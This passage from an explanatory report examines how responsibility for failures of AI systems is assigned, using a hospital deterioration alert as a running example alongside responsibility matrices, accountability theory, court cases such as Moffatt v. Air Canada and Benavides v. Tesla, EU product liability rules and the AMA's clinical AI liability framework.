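Contracts name organisations, so the people who will carry out a test still have to be identified. Project managers often use a responsibility matrix to show who is involved in each part of a job. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adapts this tool for outside experts who assess how an organisation builds and uses AI.

Kim and colleagues' matrix has rows for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. Its columns are the stages of a system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. Each cell is meant to hold a group's level of involvement at that stage, but they left the levels blank because they differ between systems. Their deployer category includes system integrators, but three of the six experts they interviewed suggested changes for companies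 that use outside models, such as making integrators a separate group.

The researchers tried the wider method on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. Four of the 11 people they interviewed held more than one role. Staff changed during both projects, and three successive teams worked on the housing system. In such an organisation, a matrix that lists only job titles would soon be out of date, and a task could lose its owner without anyone noticing.

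The document tool shows the risk of leaving out a group at the start. Leaders wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, and the intended users had little say in whether they needed the tool. The users responded poorly to it in testing, and the company never deployed it. Asking who had consulted the users would have taken much less work than building the system.

This is early evidence from two assessments of past work. The researchers did not examine the systems' data or performance, and they had no comparison group. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the study. One of the experts could not imagine any organisation where they had worked submitting to an outside assessment. A hospital can use a matrix without hiring an assessor, but the researchers did not measure whether doing so prevents failures.

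### A matrix for the hospital alert

The matrix below is for an EU hospital that has bought its alert as a medical device. Each task that needs approval has one approver, because two people who share a decision may each wait for the other. The names are suggestions, and a small hospital might give several jobs to the same person. The last column shows who would have to do the task under the AI Act once the high-risk rules apply.

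| Task | Does it | Approves it | Must be told | Owes it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the alert's purpose and known limits | Developer | Developer's safety lead | Hospital's informatics staff and ward managers | Developer |
| Test the alert before sale | Developer | Developer's safety lead, before the outside assessment | Hospital | Developer |
| Measure accuracy on the hospital's past patients | Informatics staff | Named senior doctor | Developer | Nobody |
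| Test the data feeds and what happens when they fail | Informatics staff and record-software supplier | Head of informatics | Developer and ward managers | Hospital, in part: suitable input data |
| Run a silent trial and choose the threshold | Informatics staff | Named senior doctor | Developer and ward managers | Nobody |
| Test whether nurses notice false scores | Nurse educators | Chief nurse | Informatics staff and developer | Nobody |
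| Train staff and give them time to respond | Ward managers | Chief nurse | Everyone who receives alerts | Hospital, for those who oversee the alert |
| Decide whether to launch | Named senior doctor prepares the evidence | Medical director | All wards and the developer | Nobody |
| Monitor the alert in use | Monitoring team and developer | Named senior doctor | Ward managers | Hospital and developer |
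| Retest after a change to the alert | Developer, then informatics staff | Named senior doctor | All wards | Developer, for its own product |
| Retest after a change to records or laboratory tests | Informatics staff | Named senior doctor | Developer and all wards | Nobody |
| Switch off a dangerous alert | Senior nurse on duty | No approval needed | Named senior doctor, developer and authorities | Hospital |
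| Report a serious incident | Patient-safety team | No approval needed | Developer first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Hospital |
| Tell patients that the hospital uses the alert | Ward staff | Medical director | Patients and families | Nobody |
| Check whether patients do better | Monitoring team | Medical director | Ward staff and developer | Nobody |

"Nobody" means the Act does not expressly assign the task to anyone. Medical-device law, national rules or a doctor's professional duties may still require some of it, and a hospital that skips an obvious check may struggle to show that it took proper care. But none of these sets a date, a budget or a number of patients for the informatics team's testing.

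Changes made by outsiders are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the hospital's laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units. The laboratory tells the doctors but doesn't know that the alert uses the result. The record software passes the new number along correctly, the developer has changed nothing, and the nurses see a score that looks normal. The hospital can prevent this by listing the alert's inputs and requiring the laboratory and the record-software supplier to notify the informatics staff before changing any of them.

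Rules elsewhere would cover several of these gaps. The English standard would require the hospital to consider the hazard of wrong laboratory units, the US memorandum would require a federal hospital to test before launch, and the Australian criterion would include a government hospital's nurses in the acceptance test. None of the provisions described here clearly requires anyone to measure whether fewer patients die, though the hospital may have bought the alert to reduce deaths.

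A hospital with 50 beds has too few patients to measure a small change in deaths. It could leave this measurement to a shared service covering many hospitals, list the service in its matrix, and name someone to check that its own patients are included.

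## Who should answer when the system does not work as intended?

A responsibility matrix assigns the work that should prevent a failure. If a patient is harmed anyway, people will want to know what caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who deserves blame and who should pay. The answers can point to different parties.

### One failure with four causes

Suppose a patient on a surgical ward starts bleeding internally. Her vital signs at 01:30 should trigger the hospital alert, but the model underestimates the risk from bleeding and gives her a score of 90, just below the threshold of 93. The 02:00 readings raise her score to 95, but the data feed has stalled by then, and the alert doesn't reach the ward until 03:00. The only nurse on duty has 12 patients and takes 20 minutes to get to her phone. Most alerts she receives are false, so she spends another 40 minutes on other work before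 she checks the patient and calls for help at 04:00. The patient survives with permanent kidney damage. Experts later agree that help before 03:10 would have prevented the damage.

| What went wrong | Delay | When help would have come without this fault | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored her too low | 30 minutes | 02:30 | Yes |
| The data feed stalled | 60 minutes | 03:00 | Yes |
| One nurse had 12 patients | 20 minutes | 03:40 | No |
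| The nurse put off checking | 40 minutes | 03:20 | No |

The nurse's delay is the easiest to see afterwards, because she was the last person who could have acted. But even if she had gone to the patient as soon as she read the alert, help would have come ten minutes too late. Either a better model or a working feed would have been enough for help to arrive in time.

All four faults contributed to the delay, but different parties had the duty to prevent them. The developer had to test the model and state its limits, the hospital had to maintain the feed and staff the ward, and the nurse had to respond to alerts. Blame depends on what people knew and what they could reasonably have done. A nurse with 12 patients may have broken a rule without deserving much blame, while a manager who had ignored two earlier reports of a stalled feed would deserve a lot. The patient needs money for her treatment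 whether or not anyone behaved badly, which is why the law sometimes makes a party pay without proof of fault.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise, rather than hold the person at the top responsible for everything or blame the organisation as a whole.

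Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She named three other obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

Andreas Matthias describes a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use can change the rules it acts on, so in some cases neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility won't cover them.

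This argument applies only weakly to the hospital alert. Its model stays the same between updates, and the developer could have found the weakness by testing the model on patients with internal bleeding. Even when nobody can predict a particular mistake, someone decided to put an unpredictable system on a ward and can answer for that decision. A gap in responsibility is more plausible for general-purpose agents, because their users combine tools and permissions in ways nobody has tested.

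In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people may wrongly blame the nearest human operator, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. MITRE reports that Boeing, too, initially blamed foreign pilots for the 737 MAX crashes.

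Under Elish's account, operators can still be at fault. The pilots of Flight 447 made serious errors, and the nurse left a warning unchecked for 40 minutes. The concept is a reason to ask how much control the operator had before deciding how much blame to assign.

### The integrator's share

The stalled feed shows why Müller and colleagues object to the usual choice between "design faults" and "user error". The model had not caused the stall, and the nurse could not have known about it. Investigators who considered only those two explanations would miss the longest delay of the night. The researchers argue that integrators go unnoticed as long as they do their job well, so people overlook them when something goes wrong.

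Müller and colleagues give the example of naval code in the Second World War. Most cryptography rests on very robust mathematics and usually fails where people use it. In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway Island. They broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese soon reported in a coded message that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues believe that better integration, including teaching users to vary their codewords, would have prevented this. Calling the failure "user error" would be accurate but would leave out the responsibility of whoever should have trained the users.

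The paper is an argument and does not measure how often poor integration causes harm. The defects Shao and colleagues found suggest that such faults are common, at least in open-source software. A harder objection is that integrators can themselves be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that powerful users can overrule integrators or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and that junior staff may keep quiet about risks. They therefore want integrators to have higher standing, better contract terms, mandatory training and minimum standards for their responsibilities. Before a hospital blames a technician for the stalled feed, it should check whether anyone gave her the time and authority to test it.

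### Five principles for dividing responsibility

| Responsibility follows | Who answers for the patient's injury | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Developer for the model, hospital for the feed and staffing, nurse for her own 40 minutes | Several parties may control one fault |
| Knowledge | Whoever knew that the model underrated bleeding or that the feed stalled | Rewards a party that avoids finding out |
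| Benefit | Developer and hospital, which gain money or save staff time | Patients benefit too, and gains are hard to measure |
| Professional duty | Nurse, and any doctor in charge of the patient | Misses people without a professional licence, such as most software engineers |
| Ability to pay | Developer, hospital or their insurers | Says nothing about who could have prevented the injury |

Holding the party that controls a fault responsible is the best way to prevent the next failure, since only that party can fix it. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association (AMA), similarly told Law360 that he favours holding responsible whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. He told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the software vendor, the implementer or the buyer.

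Responsibility has to depend on what a party should have found out, as well as what it knew. Otherwise a hospital that never tested the alert on patients with internal bleeding would be held less responsible than one that tested it and recorded the weakness.

The view that professionals should answer for the AI systems they use has strong defenders. According to Ehrenfeld, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, issued principles under which the physician alone would be liable. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that a panel speaker named Curtis said doctors who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also called for mandatory transparency from developers. Patients need a professional who takes charge of their care, but it doesn't follow that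 this person should answer for a data feed the professional has never seen.

Ability to pay and benefit from the system are better reasons for making a party compensate a patient than for blaming it. An injured patient shouldn't have to wait years while four parties argue over minutes. A hospital or developer can insure against such claims and spread the cost across everyone who uses the product. The insurer could pay the patient promptly and later recover the money from whoever controlled the faults.

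### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) closely resembles a failure of the retailer's customer-service assistant. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy his ticket first and apply for a bereavement discount later, but linked to a page that said he could not. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded him C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

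The tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between the airline and whoever built the chatbot, because Moffatt had claimed only against Air Canada. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, but a retailer should still expect to answer to its customers for what its assistant tells them, and to recover any money from its suppliers separately.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility between a user and a developer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. When he reached for his dropped phone, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he had not been watching the road. In August 2025 the jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about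 $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

A user's obvious mistake therefore does not always settle who is responsible. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury's percentages apply only to this crash and cannot be used to divide responsibility in others.

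The wording of a contract can lead to a very different result. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023. The software's developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts followed this approach, the hospital alert's developer could escape responsibility for the low score with one sentence in its terms, even if nurses have no practical way to detect patients the model misses.

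Courts have been strict with lawyers whose filings cite cases that an AI system invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using AI for help, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who worked it into a brief without checking the citations. The court official in charge ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 but did not punish the lawyers individually. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

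These cases support the principle of professional duty, but mostly for work that a professional can check. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has time to do so before filing, but the nurse cannot recalculate a risk score, and she gets no alert for the patients the model has missed.

Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim and Owens that courts around the US are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Alabama case is an exception, and medical cases face further obstacles. In Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School says patients may struggle to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused their injury. The companies may blame one another, and may already have agreed by contract who will bear the loss.

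English law is also unsettled. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that 761 people and organisations sent evidence to the UK's national commission on medical AI. In each group of respondents, 77% to 88% thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, though people who answer such a call are probably more worried than most. A taskforce chaired by one of England's most senior judges has confirmed that AI has no legal personality there, so a defendant could not use the argument about Air Canada's chatbot.

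### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

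A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The alert is not defective just because it misses one patient, since no predictor catches everyone. A patient would have a better case if the developer promised reliable warnings for surgical wards in the instructions even though its own tests showed that the model missed half the patients with internal bleeding.

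If the alert was defective, its manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the hospital was short of staff. It has to pay her in full, and can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the whole amount from any of them. The companies can agree by contract who finally bears the cost, but they can't take away her claim.

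An integrator, like any other company, becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. If product-safety law sets no threshold for what counts as substantial, a modification qualifies only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or raise the level of risk.

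| What the integrator does | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Sets the threshold within the range in the instructions | Not a manufacturer of the alert |
| Sells the hospital its own software for connecting the alert to the records | May be the manufacturer of that software |
| Retrains the alert for children, which the developer had ruled out | Probably a manufacturer of the modified alert |

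An integrator in the last row can still avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not affect, so it would want a record of how the alert performed before and after the change.

The directive provides compensation only for death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, so a customer who loses a $40 refund because of a retailer's assistant has to rely on consumer or contract law. It also doesn't make a hospital liable for poor staffing. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help people bring fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025, so such claims still depend on each country's law.

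### The American Medical Association's framework

The AMA, the largest physicians' group in the US, published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that doctors cannot be the last safeguard against harm from AI when other people make many of the decisions about how to build and use it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

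Bettelheim and Owens report that two weeks later the AMA called for new laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The laws would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

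The last proposal bases responsibility on control, because a doctor who must use a tool has not chosen its risks. But the AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would reduce their liability. People would also disagree about what "used as intended" means. If the instructions tell users to confirm every output with their own judgement, a developer could say that any doctor who accepted a wrong output had misused the product. A law that protects physicians would also not cover the nurse on the surgical ward.

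*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also criticizes indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose a court awards the injured patient $1 million and holds the developer responsible for 40% and the hospital for 60%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer against all claims from the alert's use, the hospital pays the full $1 million. Only the developer can correct the model, but correcting it would then save the developer nothing on claims.

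Having the developer indemnify the hospital would have a similar flaw, since a hospital that never paid for failures would have less reason to repair its data feed. It makes more sense for each party to cover losses from the faults it controls. A small developer may be unable to pay for those losses, so the AMA's demand for insurance matters as much as the wording of the clause.

KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article, argues that companies that share risk honestly will do better in clinical markets, because careful clinicians eventually read the terms. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a buyer's market and advises buyers to bargain for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, information for monitoring, and the removal of disclaimers. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a small hospital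 has much less bargaining power.

Developers can reasonably reply to the AMA that they cannot see a hospital's staffing or control its data feeds, and that if they had to pay for every bad outcome, they would raise prices or stop selling to small hospitals. Health systems can answer that they often can't inspect the model and that a vendor may add AI to software they already use. Both replies support dividing liability according to what each party controls, but neither justifies a clause that moves all of it to one side.

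### Does a human reviewer secure accountability?

Many policies rely on a person to review an AI system's output and take responsibility for the decision. This helps because the reviewer can notice unusual circumstances, and people affected by the decision have someone to ask for an explanation.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Agencies and vendors can present the reviewer as a safeguard before a failure and blame the reviewer after it. The earlier experiments on automation bias support Green's claim that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight.

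In the hospital case, reviewing alerts lets a nurse reject false ones but doesn't help her catch problems for which the system raises no alert. Her review therefore offers no protection against the two faults that mattered most, the model's low score at 01:30 and the stalled feed half an hour later.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and to give the public a say before they adopt the system. He does not propose removing people from decisions. The simulation with 48 nurses would provide the kind of evidence about oversight that he wants. Green wrote about government decisions, and public approval of every hospital alert would be slow, but a hospital could present its evidence to a committee that includes patients.

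The trials in Sweden and Kenya are a reason not to take Green's criticism too far, because both kept clinicians in charge and improved results. They show that human review can work in a particular arrangement, and a hospital can test whether it does. The AMA's position on human oversight is close to Green's. As Yesil (2026) summarises it in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, oversight cannot make up for inadequate design or missing evidence.

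A reviewer should answer for a decision only to the extent that she had the information, time and authority to change it. By that standard, the nurse on the surgical ward might answer for part of her 40 minutes.

### What test records can and cannot prove

The parties can divide responsibility according to what each controls only if they can find out which fault occurred. A full incident record, with the time of each step, lets an expert work out what happened that night. A score of 90 calculated on time from correct readings suggests that the fault was in the model, while a gap between 02:00 and 03:00 suggests that it was in the feed.

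Many hospitals may lack the records needed to trace a failure. Yesil, whose company works on health AI, says clinical AI tools routinely read patient records through shared accounts that hide who used them. The hospital then can't show whether a failure came from the algorithm, poor integration or a clinician's misuse. Secrecy about the model can also make the cause of a failure hard to find. MITRE describes a prison inmate who was denied parole, despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of an error in the data fed into COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS is proprietary, so neither inmates nor judges can see how it reaches its results.

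The party that holds the records may also be the defendant. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, and a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. The EU's new directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can still try to prove that it was not.

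Test results from before the failure can show what a party knew. If the hospital's silent trial found that the alert missed half the patients with internal bleeding, the hospital can't claim that the missed patient was unexpected. It would have to show what it did about the weakness, such as telling surgical wards not to rely on the alert. A hospital that never ran the trial would have no such results to explain, which would leave it better off than one that tested carefully. To prevent this, courts and regulators should treat the absence of an obvious test as a failing in itself.

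Average results are weaker evidence about an individual patient. Suppose a sound version of the alert catches 80 of every 100 patients with internal bleeding, and a faulty version catches only 50. If the sound version catches everyone the faulty one does, the fault explains 30 of the faulty version's 50 misses, or 60%. In a civil court that decides by what is more likely than not, a missed patient might then prove that the fault caused the miss. If the faulty version caught 70 patients, the fault would explain only 10 of its 30 misses, or 33%. On these averages alone, all 30 patients would lose, even though the fault had harmed 10 of them.

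An expert can get a better answer from stored inputs by running both versions on the patient's own readings. This works for a risk predictor that always gives the same score for the same data. The retailer's assistant may answer the same question differently each time, so the retailer has to keep the original conversation and the tool calls.

Logs can't show what the nurse would have done if the alert had come at 01:30, or whether earlier help would have saved the patient's kidneys. The simulation shows how other nurses responded on average under similar conditions, and a medical expert has to answer the question about the kidneys. A signed acceptance test is evidence only that the alert met certain criteria on a certain date, and the patient's lawyer will ask whether those criteria included internal bleeding, a stalled feed and a night shift with one nurse.
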